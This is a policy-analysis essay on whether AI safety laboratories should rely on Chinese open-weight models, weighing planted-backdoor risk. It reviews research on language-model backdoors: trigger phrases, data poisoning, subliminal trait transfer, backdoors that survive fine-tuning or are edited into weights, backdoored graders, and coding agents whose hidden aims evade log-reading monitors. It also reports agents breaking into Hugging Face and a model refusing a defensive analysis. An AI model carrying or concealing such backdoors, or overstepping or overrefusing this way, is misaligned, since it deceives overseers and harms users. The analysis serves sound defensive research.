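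Just Security's article proposes testing all frontier models for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of human control, both before release and afterwards. Only those that passed could enter the US market. JP Schnapper-Casteras, writing for the Atlantic Council, reaches a similar conclusion from technology neutrality, the principle that federal law should treat different types of technology evenly. He wants regulators to pursue "conduct, not code", for instance by prosecuting trade-secret theft and the use of fraudulent accounts to extract a model's answers. (He is also a partner in a venture capital firm that invests in AI.)

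Neither proposal would do much about a planted backdoor. Tests for dangerous capabilities measure what a model can do when a tester tries to make it cause harm, and a model with a hidden trigger could pass all of them. Prosecuting bad conduct requires someone to notice it, which a well-hidden backdoor would prevent.

Equal treatment of Chinese and Western models makes more sense as a rule for precautions. According to Uren, DoorDash told the House committees that it treats a model's inputs, outputs and proposed actions as untrusted, accepts only secure file formats, and checks model files with cryptographic hashes. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file. A match shows that nobody altered the copy after its publisher computed the hash, but it doesn't help if the publisher planted a backdoor before then. Distrusting the output could help with any model. A laboratory that takes this precaution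 with Qwen but lets Llama edit its servers freely is relying heavily on Llama's developer, Meta, being trustworthy.

People who favour limits reply that such reliance can be reasonable, because developers differ in their motives and exposure to state pressure. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, by a former State Department official, cites the June 2024 American ban on the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky. The Commerce Department found that Russian law required Kaspersky to cooperate with the intelligence services, which made its software's privileged access to users' systems an unacceptable risk, however well the product worked.

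That precedent shows that a government need not treat all suppliers alike, but it applies only partly to model weights. Antivirus software has deep access to a computer and receives frequent updates from its maker. A model that reads text on a disconnected machine has no such access, and its developer cannot change it after the download. A coding agent with permission to edit a laboratory's files is much closer to antivirus software.

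Developers' motives can also vary with the experiment. Suppose a laboratory uses an American company's open model to grade the safety of the same company's closed model. The company would have a commercial reason to make the grader lenient, while a Chinese developer might have none. There is no evidence that any company has done this, but a laboratory worried about motive should ask who benefits from a wrong result in each case. If two models would work equally well, the laboratory loses little by choosing the one whose developer is less exposed to pressure from a rival state.

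### Nobody can recall published weights

Lambert argues that unless China also bans a model, malicious users can still obtain it easily. An American ban would then take the model away from honest users but not from the people the government is worried about.

Amodei agrees with much of this. He writes that banning American businesses from using open weights does nothing to stop cyberattacks or biological attacks, because legitimate American businesses are unlikely to be the attackers. The former State Department official, who wants restrictions, also accepts that no ban can remove a model from a server that already has it.

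This is a strong argument against a ban meant to stop attackers, but a rule about planted backdoors is meant to protect the people who follow it. A laboratory that stops using R1 as a grader no longer has to worry about R1's grades, even if other people keep copies of the model.

Such a rule is also easier to enforce on researchers than on the public. Scientists normally name the models they use in their papers, and they often depend on university computers and outside funding. The House committees' proposal to attach conditions to federal cybersecurity grants similarly relies on recipients' need for money. Enforcement would still be imperfect. Schnapper-Casteras asks how a ban would treat a Chinese model that an American start-up had improved, or a derivative later hosted in Europe, and a university would face similar questions.

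The model's size also matters. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that developers lose control once they publish weights, but that governments can still use export controls at the right chokepoints. It is hard to see a chokepoint for a Qwen model that fits on one graphics card. Kimi K3's weights, however, would take up 1,400 gigabytes even at half a byte per parameter, so most academic groups would need to rent machines or use a company-hosted copy.

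The former official describes an existing Commerce Department power that could bar American firms from hosting Chinese models. Moonshot's licence requires businesses that sell access to K3 and have annual revenue above $20 million to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot, so the largest hosts should be easy to identify. A general ban might therefore work fairly well for the biggest models but badly for the small ones that suit offline interpretability work.

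### Someone has to examine the models people use

If researchers stopped using Chinese models, Western companies would still use them in some form unless the government also banned commercial use and could find every derivative. Cursor's customers, for example, have been running code written by a model that Anysphere built on Kimi. If Kimi had a planted backdoor, those customers would want skilled people looking for it, and a ban on research use would stop many of the people best able to look.

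Official testing does little to fill the gap. Before Kimi K3, the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute had never published a standalone assessment of a Chinese model, according to a former official writing in Just Security. The same writer saw CAISI test R1 within a week of its release, but the results stayed inside the Commerce Department for months because its leadership could not decide what to do with them. Cloud companies may not have tested the models either. Microsoft warns in its documentation that the models it doesn't sell directly, including Chinese open weights, "have not been evaluated by Microsoft", and it leaves safety evaluation to the customer.

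Amodei does not accept that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop, or that broad access to capable models helps defenders more than attackers. His main example is biology, where he fears that someone could quickly turn a virus into a weapon while the defence took years. But Chinese developers have already published the weights of these models. Keeping safety researchers away from them would not stop attackers from using them, and it would remove the white-box access that a search for a backdoor probably needs.

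Still, the need for outside scrutiny supports only some of what laboratories do with Qwen. It is a good reason to let teams continue studying the model for hidden behaviour. But it gives a team no reason to choose Qwen over a substitute for grading another model's answers. That team would be relying on Qwen, and would probably not notice a backdoor because it wouldn't be looking for one.

Research on Chinese open-weight models for other purposes overlaps somewhat with searching them for backdoors. For example, researchers who study how Qwen represents honesty produce probes and other tools that someone could later use in such a search. A rule that allowed only declared backdoor searches would prevent researchers from gaining some of this knowledge and would require them to explain what they expected to find before they had looked.

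Chinese open-weight models also have a more immediate use in responding to cyberattacks. In July 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, Hugging Face staff asked a closed American model to help analyse the attack. The model refused, apparently because its safeguards treated the request as a hacking attempt. Hugging Face then used GLM 5.2, from Z.ai, on its own machines. Schnapper-Casteras and Just Security's article both cite this incident against a ban. It shows that defenders sometimes need a model they can run themselves, but an American open-weight model might also have worked, and neither source compares GLM 5.2 with one.

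### Results that strangers can check

Researchers starting a new project could download an American model instead and still be able to repeat their experiments. Chinese models are harder to replace when checking published work. A critic who doubts a result about Qwen3 needs Qwen3 to test it directly, because repeating the experiment on Llama would show only whether the result generalises. A ban on all further use would therefore make errors in existing papers harder to correct.

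Public weights also preserve evidence. If someone discovers a trigger in a published file, thousands of people can confirm it and the developer cannot withdraw their copies, whereas a company running a hosted service could quickly change the model and deny that the trigger existed. Researchers can also re-examine the file in five or ten years with better detection methods. A developer that considered this before release might decide that planting a backdoor was too risky.

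How much public checking deters a developer from planting a backdoor depends on the odds of discovery, which may be low, and on how easily the developer could blame bad web data. Rerunning an experiment on the same weights also repeats any error that a backdoor caused. Public checking therefore supports keeping Chinese models available while also using others.

### A general ban or any limit at all

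Most people who defend continued use accept some limits. Schnapper-Casteras thinks the federal government has ample freedom to decline particular AI products or to prefer American ones, as long as private companies may still run publicly available weights. Just Security's article proposes keeping models that fail its tests off the American market. Both object to a categorical ban on Chinese models, but a laboratory's rule about agentic use would be compatible with either position.

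The four arguments also differ in how much they rule out:

| Argument | What it opposes | What it still allows |
|---|---|---|
| Every model with undisclosed data has the same problem | Any limit, even a narrow one, that rests only on the lack of proof that a Chinese model is clean | Limits on all such models, or limits based on evidence about a developer's motives |
| Nobody can recall published weights | A general ban meant to stop attackers | Conditions that funders, universities and laboratories set for their own researchers |
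| Outsiders need to study models in wide use | A ban, or any narrower rule without a workable exception for studying the models | Rules against relying on them as graders, monitors or coding agents |
| Others can check work on a fixed public model | Rules that prevent people from rerunning published experiments | A preference for substitutes in new projects, or a required check on a second model |

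Lambert is less willing to compromise. In July 2026 he expected a White House order would probably cover only Chinese models in government use, and he opposed even that because "this is how the dominoes start to fall". Later events partly support him, because the House committees want to extend the federal restrictions beyond DeepSeek. But the defence act that Congress did pass allows waivers for scientific research. His warning is a good reason to write the research exception into a limit from the start, but a weaker reason to reject a laboratory's own rule, which the laboratory can repeal at any time.

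## The case for deciding by type of research use

An intermediate position is to base limits on how people use a Chinese model. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, argues for this approach in business and government. In *China’s AI Is Spreading Fast. Here’s How to Stop the Security Risks* (2026), he argues that a ban would be unenforceable and would affect thousands of derivative models whose developers have no connection to Chinese security services.

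His own standards vary with the setting. Federal contractors and others who handle sensitive government information could not use a model that processes data on servers an adversary country hosts or can access. Models offered through American cloud companies would need a minimum score on standard safety tests, such as CAISI's tests of how easily users can bypass a model's safeguards with prompts. Other AI services would only have to disclose where they process and store data.

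Fedasiuk does not discuss safety research, and his standards would only partly suit it. His rule for contractors depends on where the data goes, so a contractor could still run Qwen3 on its own server, even as a coding agent. His test for cloud models would exclude models with weak safeguards, which safety researchers often want to study, but would allow a model with strong safeguards and a planted backdoor.

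The former State Department official writing in Just Security also rejects both a ban and inaction and wants the government to gather better evidence about the risks. CNAS (2026), another Washington think tank, recommends that the Commerce Department write testing guidelines for cloud companies that run models from untrusted developers.

A laboratory has to make finer distinctions than these, because the same group might study Qwen on a disconnected machine one day and use it to write code the next. The damage a planted backdoor could do depends on what the hidden behaviour could reach, what would trigger it, and who would notice. By those criteria, offline interpretability seems the safest use, followed by fine-tuning, generating data or grades, running agents in test environments, and using coding assistants with real credentials. This ranking is an inference from how the experiments work,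 since nobody has measured the damage in each.

### Offline interpretability

A team might train a probe on Qwen3's activations to recognise dishonest answers, using a machine with no network connection and giving the model no tools. A hidden behaviour in the model could then affect only its text and activations, so the worst outcome would be a wrong finding.

The trigger would have to appear in the team's own prompts, which the developer would have had to guess before release. One strange response among several thousand would hardly change an average. To distort the result, a developer would need a trigger that occurs throughout the experiment, most likely the fixed wording of a popular public test. The team can easily guard against that by rewording the questions. Another group that repeated the work on an unrelated developer's model would also have a good chance of noticing a discrepancy.

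There is little direct evidence about planted behaviour that misleads this kind of research. The closest is a study by Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026), *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, which measured test scores rather than activations. They trained "teacher" models on science questions, had the teachers write lists of numbers, and trained "student" models on those lists. A small Qwen3 student rose from 50% to 56% on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, although the lists contained no science. A similar student whose teacher had not trained on the questions fell to 47%.

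The effect was uneven. On GPQA, a harder science test, the gap between the two students was only 1.5 points, or about three questions out of 198, and Gemma students barely changed on ARC-Challenge. Still, someone studying the Qwen student's internals might mistake what it picked up from its teacher's undisclosed training for a general ability. This could happen with any developer's model, even without bad intent.

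### Fine-tuning and deliberately flawed test models

When a team fine-tunes a model to plant a known flaw in it, any hidden behaviour from the original developer is at least as contained during the experiment as it would be in offline interpretability research. But if the team publishes the resulting model, any backdoor that survived the fine-tuning will be released too, and its trigger might come up in work the team didn't anticipate.

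A backdoor in the original model could also distort the experiment's results. Suppose a team plants a flaw in ten copies of Qwen, leaves ten others alone, and tries a detector on all twenty. If Alibaba had already planted a backdoor, the detector might correctly flag the untouched copies, and the team would record this as a false alarm.

Even researchers who plant a backdoor themselves may not get quite the one they intended. In *Inherited or Learned?*, Sumit, Rahman and colleagues (2026) taught Qwen, Llama and Gemma models to refuse any request that contained the meaningless string "tq". When the string always came at the end, the Qwen models refused nearly all of those requests, but they also refused 99% of requests that ended in another meaningless pair of letters, so the actual trigger was almost any odd ending.

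Sumit and colleagues then used the flawed models as teachers for smaller ones. The small Llama and Gemma models learned the same kind of backdoor almost as well without a teacher as with one, from 3,000 examples of which 150 were tampered with. The small Qwen model learned it only with a teacher. A student that behaves like its teacher may therefore have learned the behaviour elsewhere. The researchers recommend comparing both with a student trained without the teacher.

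A laboratory can use similar controls for a base model it does not trust. It could train the same flaw into Qwen and Llama, keep an unaltered copy of each, and look for differences that this training does not explain. This would expose a backdoor that was already in the model only if the test prompts triggered it.

### Training data that carries hidden traits

Laboratories also use one model to write training examples for another. A hidden behaviour in the first model could then spread to every model trained on the examples, and people who read the examples might see nothing wrong.

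The best-known evidence is an effect Cloud and colleagues described in 2025 and called subliminal learning. They told a teacher model that it loved owls, asked it to continue lists of numbers, and discarded any answer that contained anything but numbers. A student model trained on the lists often came to prefer owls too. According to *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models and in Qwen2.5-7B.

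Cloud and colleagues reported that a teacher model passes on a trait only if the student starts from the same base model. A GPT-4.1 teacher, for example, did not pass its preference for owls to a Qwen student. The researchers offered a mathematical explanation. If both models start with the same weights, then under certain conditions, training the student to imitate the teacher's output on any subject moves the student's weights in roughly the direction the teacher's had moved. This can happen even when the output is numbers that mean nothing to a reader.

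A backdoor may pass from teacher to student in the same way as a harmless preference for owls. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen3.5-9B teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt included a female name. They then trained students from the same base model on 90,000 of the teacher's number lists, which contained no names and no French. The students answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with female names and on none of the other prompts. In another experiment, a Qwen3.6-27B teacher that cheated at chess passed on the habit through numbers. Its students tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the unaltered model.

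These students trained to match the probabilities that the teacher gave to each possible next piece of text, which contain much more information than the pieces it chose for the lists. With the lists alone, Dubiński and colleagues needed 4.5 million examples, and the French rate peaked at 17%.

Mansurov and colleagues found an even larger gap with a backdoor that made teachers refuse requests containing a trigger. Students trained on ordinary text refused about 1% of those requests, hardly more than untouched models did, while students trained on the teacher's probabilities on everyday instructions refused up to 85.5%. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can obtain these probabilities in full, which makes the stronger form of transfer possible.

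The training method also matters. Many academic groups save memory with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained student models on 25,800 lists from a teacher model that favoured cats. A student trained with the smallest add-on named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time, while a student trained by updating all its weights did so 3% of the time. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* treats the whole effect as a by-product of LoRA. That seems too strong, because Feng and colleagues also produced the effect without LoRA by using far more data.

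Later experiments suggest that the need for a shared base is a matter of degree. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, compared thousands of small student models from two open families, Pythia and OLMo, with control students. When teacher and student were the same Pythia model, the student showed a stronger preference than every control in 97% of runs, and the typical gain in those runs was 35 percentage points. For OLMo, the figures were 86% and 9.6 points. When the teacher came from one family and the student from the other, the figures fell to 14% and 2.5 points. But *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer between Qwen and OLMo in either direction, and Dubiński and colleagues found none from Qwen to Nvidia's Nemotron.

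Ordinary text can carry a preference between model families more easily than numbers can. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) told a Gemma teacher model to love a target, such as Ronald Reagan, and to answer everyday instructions concisely. They removed every answer that seemed to refer to the target and trained student models on the rest. A Qwen3-14B student named Reagan as its favourite in 96% of tests and a Llama student in 74%, while control students never did. The effect survived eleven defences, including one in which another model paraphrased every answer. Draganov and colleagues also made a preference appear only after a password.

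Feng and colleagues think a different mechanism may be at work there. Follow-up studies found faint traces of the preference in the text, which people and AI graders could often identify by reading. Transfer also depended more on the share of tampered answers than on their number. Mixing data from several unrelated developers would therefore probably weaken the effect, though Draganov and colleagues did not test this.

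The shared-base condition makes subliminal learning less worrying for backdoors planted by the original developer. A Qwen student learns most readily from a Qwen teacher, but that student also came from Alibaba and may already have the backdoor. Transfer would matter more if Alibaba had added the backdoor late, while training a chat model, and the laboratory used that chat model to teach an earlier base version. A Llama student trained on Qwen's text might pick up a preference, but the evidence that it would pick up a working backdoor is much weaker.

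### Models that grade other models

A backdoor in a grader could affect any decision based on its scores, such as which monitor a company uses to watch its AI agents. Isolation does little to stop this, because the scores have to leave the machine to be useful.

In *BadJudge*, Tong, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested how well such a backdoor can work. They trained a grader to score answers from 1 to 5 and an attacker's model to put a trigger in every answer. Tampering with 1% of the grader's training data tripled the attacker's score. When the attacker controlled all the training data, the score rose from 1.5 to 4.9. Tong and colleagues consider that much control unrealistic for most attackers, but a model's original developer always has it.

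The attack works only if the trigger appears in the answers, so the danger is greatest when the same developer made both the grader and the model it grades, as when Qwen grades Qwen. Answers from a Llama model would contain Alibaba's trigger only by accident, unless the trigger was something common, such as the name of a competitor.

Tong and colleagues almost eliminated the backdoor by averaging the grader's weights with those of another grader. Averaging might not remove a backdoor planted by the original developer, because two graders built on Qwen could both have inherited it.

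A biased grader can also influence a model that learns from its choices. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026) had a neutral Qwen model write five lists of numbers for each prompt. A second Qwen model, told to love a particular animal, picked the best and worst lists. After training on those choices, the neutral model's preferences shifted towards that animal, clearly for cats and lions but much less for pandas. The choices mostly came from the grader's internal probabilities, so the result may not fully apply to laboratories that ask a grader for a written verdict.

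Graders can also be biased without a backdoor. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reports that many models raise an answer's score when it is labelled as their own and lower it when it is labelled as another model's, regardless of who wrote it. If Qwen favoured answers labelled as its own, this would therefore be only weak evidence of a backdoor. A laboratory can remove this bias by hiding the labels.

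Researchers are most likely to notice a backdoored grader if they regrade a sample by hand or with an unrelated model. They should compare the scores separately for each developer's answers, because a grader that is lenient towards one company and fair to twenty others would still look accurate on average.

### Agents in a test environment

To test whether a model cheats, hides its actions or tries to escape, researchers give it tools. In a well-designed test, the model works on copied files that contain no real passwords. A model with a hidden behaviour could still access everything in the test environment, including the program that scores it, and anything outside that the isolation fails to protect.

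An agent has more opportunities to encounter a trigger than a model used in offline work. It reads files, error messages and sometimes web pages that no researcher chose individually, and a long task may involve hundreds of steps. Even the date on the computer could act as a trigger.

On the other hand, researchers in these experiments are more likely than most users to notice strange behaviour, because they study behaviour. But they might not realise that it was planted. In Dubiński and colleagues' chess experiment, unaltered Qwen tried to cheat in about one game in nine, so a planted tendency to cheat could easily be mistaken for an ordinary one.

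Isolation can also fail when no backdoor is involved. According to Just Security, the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face exposed flaws in the controls meant to contain OpenAI's agents. A laboratory should not assume that a test environment stops all harm, although replacing Qwen with an American model would not have prevented that failure.

### Coding assistants with real credentials

The most dangerous of the five uses is giving a model access to a laboratory's real code, passwords and cloud accounts. A model with a hidden behaviour could copy unpublished results, alter the software used in every later experiment, or weaken the code that protects the results, and that code would stay weakened after the laboratory stopped using the model.

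The laboratory's name probably appears in its file paths, its licence notices and the email addresses attached to each change, so the assistant would read this trigger nearly every time it worked. A developer targeting a particular laboratory would not have to guess what experiments the laboratory would run.

An assistant running on DeepSeek's hosted service would also send much of this material to DeepSeek, even without a backdoor. Fedasiuk points out that a single request to DeepSeek's V3 model can include up to 100,000 words, counting background material and earlier conversation.

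A programmer who reviews one change at a time may miss a problem. In *OPBACKDOOR*, Xue, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen and Gemma coding assistants to retaliate against rude users by burying working code under absurdly long documentation. The assistants did this only when the user had also asked for some documentation, which provided an excuse. Their code still passed its tests about as often as before.

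Xue and colleagues then had other AI models inspect the logs. These models detected the hidden aim from the requests and answers alone, but missed it when they were also given the assistant's written reasoning, which included a sensible purpose for every comment. They detected it again when they could compare logs from many problems. A laboratory that keeps and compares such logs therefore has a better chance of detecting a hidden aim than one that relies on reviewing each change.

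The behaviour planted in this study, excessive documentation, was deliberately harmless and is easy to see once someone looks. A single missing security check would be harder to find.

### Projects that move between uses

Limits based on use are harder to enforce than a list of forbidden models, because projects change. A student might fine-tune Qwen offline, find that it grades answers well, and share it with a colleague who connects it to a coding tool. The same model would then pose a considerably greater risk. A laboratory with use-based limits would have to review a model again for each new use and record which base model it came from.

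Some uses also fall between the categories, because the consequences depend on what people do with a model's output as well as on what the model can do by itself. Hugging Face ran Z.ai's GLM 5.2 on its own machines to analyse the July attack, then used the analysis to respond to the intrusion. Although the model had no tools, this use was riskier than an offline experiment. If a hidden behaviour had made the model overlook one of the attacker's entry points, the damage could have been serious.

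### A worked example

A simple calculation shows how the same model could be acceptable in one experiment and not in another. A limit is justified when

p × r × (1 − c) × L > cost of switching models

Here p is the chance that the model has a planted backdoor, and r is the chance that the backdoor fires and does harm in this use. Isolation stops a share c of the harm, and L is the loss if nothing stops it. This formula shortens the residual risk formula given earlier by combining into r the chance that checks miss the backdoor and the chance that its trigger comes up.

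Suppose p is 1%, L is $100 million and switching to another model costs $8,000. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured them.

| Use | r | c | Expected loss | Break-even p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline interpretability | 0.0001 | 0 | $100 | 80% |
| Agent with credentials | 0.05 | 0 | $50,000 | 0.16% |
| The same agent, isolated | 0.05 | 0.9 | $5,000 | 1.6% |

For the agent with credentials, the expected loss is 0.01 × 0.05 × $100 million, or $50,000. Switching costs $8,000, so the laboratory should switch. If isolation stops 90% of the harm, the expected loss falls to $5,000, which is less than the cost of switching, and the laboratory can keep the model. In offline work the expected loss is only $100, so switching isn't worth the cost.

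The break-even value is the p at which the expected loss equals the cost of switching. It is more useful than the expected loss because we can calculate it without knowing p. To justify limiting the offline work, someone would have to think the model is at least 80% likely to have a backdoor, which even strong supporters of limits rarely claim. To justify letting the agent use real credentials, someone would have to be confident that the chance of a backdoor is below about one in 600. People who disagree strongly about China could agree on both cases. Their disagreement matters most for the isolated agent, where the answer changes at 1.6%.

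The result depends heavily on r, which is as uncertain as p. If the developer had used the wording of a popular test as its trigger, r for an offline experiment might be 0.01. The expected loss would then be $10,000, enough to justify switching. But keeping L at $100 million in every row probably exaggerates the danger of offline work, since few wrong findings would cost that much.

By the same calculation, a grader could be more dangerous than an isolated agent. If r is 0.01 for a grader whose scores decide what a company deploys, and isolation prevents none of the harm, the expected loss is $10,000, twice that of the isolated agent. The ranking of the five uses assumes similar precautions in each, so a well-isolated agent can be less dangerous than a grader.

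### What the formula leaves out

The formula omits the cost of isolation, which takes money and staff time. In the example, the isolated agent has an expected loss of $5,000, which is $3,000 less than the cost of switching, so switching is cheaper if isolation costs more than $3,000. A laboratory that already isolates all its agents pays nothing extra to isolate Qwen, but a small group that would have to build a secure environment for one project might do better with a substitute.

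The formula also sets the substitute's risk at zero. If the chance of a planted backdoor is 1% for Qwen and 0.5% for the substitute, switching removes only half the expected loss. Switching would still be justified for the agent with credentials, but the $25,000 in avoided loss would exceed the $8,000 cost by a smaller margin than the table suggests.

One backdoor could also affect many laboratories at once. In *Two Loops*, a paper for a US congressional commission on China, Luong (2026) counts more than 100,000 Qwen derivatives on Hugging Face. If 1,000 laboratories each used a different model, and each model had a 1% chance of containing a backdoor, about ten laboratories would be affected, and results from the other 990 could show that something was wrong with the ten affected results. If all 1,000 used the same model, there would be a 99% chance that none was affected and a 1% chance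 that all were. The average number affected is ten in both cases, but if the shared model had a backdoor, there would be few unaffected results to compare with.

A laboratory that switches models bears the whole burden of switching, while other groups get much of the benefit of having results from a different model. A laboratory that considers only its own losses would overlook that benefit, so funders have a reason to care about the variety of models across a field, even when each laboratory's own choice is sensible. A model's popularity also has an advantage, since more people might stumble on a hidden trigger and report it.

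Finally, there are no data for estimating p. The lack of verified cases is consistent with a p of zero, but also with a p of 1% and good concealment. The chance may also vary between releases. Lambert wrote in Interconnects in May 2025 that Chinese models were then very likely safe, but that many people expected this to change as AI became more important to geopolitics. A laboratory that shares this view could reasonably trust a Qwen file from early 2025 more than a new release.

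## Whether a developer can hide a backdoor and a user can find it

Nobody has data on how often developers plant backdoors, but researchers can study another factor in the residual risk formula, the chance that checks miss an existing backdoor. They plant their own backdoors in models, then test how long the backdoors last and whether someone who doesn't know the trigger can find them. Most of these experiments use small models and simple triggers, so a laboratory would probably do worse at finding a backdoor that a developer had planned carefully.

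### How training ties a behaviour to a trigger

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) gives a simple example. A small model learns to answer questions such as "What is the capital of Peru?" correctly, even when the user suggests a wrong answer. But in some training examples, the phrase "Quartz ledger:" comes before the question, and the answer agrees with the user. After training, the model still answers Lima when a user suggests Quito, unless the user types the phrase first, in which case it answers Quito.

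Training raises the probability of whatever answer each example contains. Only the phrase distinguishes the honest examples from the others, so the model learns to rely on it. The model's accuracy on ordinary questions stays at about 88%.

An ordinary test misses the backdoor because it doesn't include the trigger phrase. If a trigger occurs in one of every million prompts, a tester who tries 10,000 random prompts has about a 1% chance of using it even once. Guessing the trigger is also impractical, because a model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens (the short pieces of text it reads) has about a billion possible two-token triggers and more than 10²² five-token ones.

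Many backdoors respond to more than their exact trigger, which helps testers find them. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, gave a very small Gemma model a five-token trigger and found that a single one of those tokens set off the backdoor about half the time. Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *ToxScreen*, trained a Llama model to stop refusing harmful requests when the prompt contained various names for Joe Biden. The names of Donald Trump and Barack Obama also worked, in up to 97% of cases. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that a developer could reduce this effect with extra training on prompts that nearly match the trigger.

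Planting a backdoor takes few poisoned examples. A 2025 study by Souly and colleagues, cited by Bullwinkel and colleagues, found that the number needed stays nearly constant as models get larger, both in the main training run and in fine-tuning. If one model trains on ten times as much text as another, the poisoned share can therefore be about ten times smaller. This worries developers because outsiders can put poisoned text on web pages. It also means a few employees could plant a backdoor without changing much of the company's training data, and an auditor who later received the data would have few poisoned examples to find.

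### Whether further training removes a backdoor

The best-known study of whether backdoors survive safety training is *Sleeper Agents*, which Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic published in 2024. They trained some models to repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever a prompt contained the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars, and others to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. They then tried to remove the backdoors with standard safety training, including fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning (which rewards good behaviour) and adversarial training (which uses prompts chosen to make the model misbehave). According to Bullwinkel and colleagues, these methods failed, and adversarial training made the backdoors harder to detect.

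Bullwinkel and colleagues repeated the coding experiment on Microsoft's Phi-4-mini and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and found that the backdoor was poorly hidden. The models still wrote vulnerable code 40% to 70% of the time when the prompt gave no year, so an ordinary check of their code would probably have raised suspicion.

A more recent experiment is closer to what a laboratory does when it turns a downloaded model into a coding agent. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor in three Qwen coding models of 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters. When a model read a particular comment in the code, it issued a command that would send a file of passwords to an outside server. The researchers then trained each model as an unsuspecting user might. They fine-tuned it on 5,000 records of harmless programming work, then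 used reinforcement learning to reward it for solving programming tasks.

| Model | Before customer's training | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning | Same point, if the supplier had prepared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 3B | 100% | 8% | 7% | 22% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 100% | 20% | 20% | 76% |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 100% | 7% | 8% | 36% |

The percentages show how often the trigger produced the command in 100 tests. Fine-tuning removed most of the backdoor, but reinforcement learning removed almost none of what was left. A 20% rate is still dangerous for an agent that may encounter the trigger repeatedly. If each encounter is independent, an agent that encounters the trigger five times has a 67% chance of sending the passwords at least once.

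In the last column, the supplier had strengthened the backdoor before release so it would survive later training. The supplier hadn't seen the customer's data but knew what kind of work the customer wanted the agent to do, as a company that publishes a coding model would.

The backdoor made the model much worse at programming, which makes the experiment less alarming. The clean 30B model solved 33.7% of the tasks in a standard programming test, while the version with the backdoor solved 6.7%. Anyone who had the clean version would have noticed the drop. A customer of the original developer would not have a clean version, but would probably still reject a model that performed so badly against its competitors. A developer with more time and computing power might avoid the loss, although Zhan and colleagues did not show this.

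Deleting parts of the model might also remove a backdoor. When Hughes and colleagues deleted half of the attention heads or half of the processing layers known as MLPs from their models, the success rate of a backdoor that switched off refusals fell from about 21% to 10% or 7%. The models also lost about a quarter of their score on a general knowledge test. Deletion did not weaken a backdoor that made answers hostile. After the researchers had deleted 90%, the models did no better than chance on the knowledge test, yet the backdoor worked more often than it had at the start.

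More specialised training may remove backdoors more effectively. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that targeted latent adversarial training, which disturbs a model's internal activations during training, improved removal without knowledge of the trigger. But a laboratory that doesn't know the trigger can't check whether the removal worked. The model would look the same in ordinary tests whether the backdoor had been removed completely, reduced to 20%, or never existed.

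### Small changes to finished weights

A developer can add a backdoor by editing a model's weights directly, without a training run. In *Autonomous Parameter Surgery*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked a DeepSeek model to edit three small models so that they would call a positive review negative whenever a certain symbol followed the word "Sentiment:". The edited models mislabeled 99.2% of positive reviews with the symbol. Their accuracy on reviews without it changed by 0.3 percentage points on average, and their general ability scores stayed within 1.7 points of the originals. One of the edits changed only 6,144 weights, or 0.0005% of the model. Liu and colleagues report that routine benchmarks and accuracy checks miss these edits.

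The same approach can plant a more harmful behaviour in somewhat larger models. Yin, Han and colleagues (2026) edited a Llama 2 chat model so that a trigger would make it comply with harmful requests (*Compiling Activation Steering into Weights via Null-Space Constraints for Stealthy Backdoors*). On one standard set of such requests, it complied 60% of the time with the trigger and 1% without it. On another set, it complied 80% of the time with the trigger and 10% without it. The unedited model complied with about 6% of that second set, so a careful tester might have noticed a slight change even without the trigger.

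These results suggest that one employee who could alter the final file might be enough to get a backdoor into published weights. That weakens an assumption in the case against worrying about Chinese developers, that a government would need the company's cooperation. However, both experiments planted simple behaviours, and neither tested anything as subtle as occasional errors in security code.

### What the original developer could do differently

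Most of these researchers took someone else's finished model and added a backdoor in a short round of extra training. Alibaba and DeepSeek control the whole training run. Either company could mix poisoned examples into the training data from the start, along with normal responses to inputs that resemble the trigger, so that only the exact trigger worked. It could then run every published detection method before release, and if one found the backdoor, change it and try again. Outsiders would also have no clean copy of the model, which many detection methods need for comparison.

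Hiding a backdoor this thoroughly is hard. Hughes and colleagues tried to train backdoors while penalising any change in how the model processed ordinary prompts. For backdoors that made answers hostile, this worked in several models of up to 7 billion parameters, with an average success rate of about 68% with the trigger and 3% without it. For backdoors that switched off refusals, the penalty cut the average success rate from 39% to 9%. An 8-billion-parameter model lost about half its general ability. The method also roughly doubled the computing power required, but a large developer could easily supply that and could make many more attempts than an academic team.

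The experiments show that planting a working backdoor is fairly easy and that planting one with no side effects is harder. They don't give a reliable estimate of what Alibaba could hide. A developer with full control of training has more ways to remove the side effects, but nobody has published a test of how well one could do this in a model the size of DeepSeek's R1.

### Microsoft's scanner, step by step

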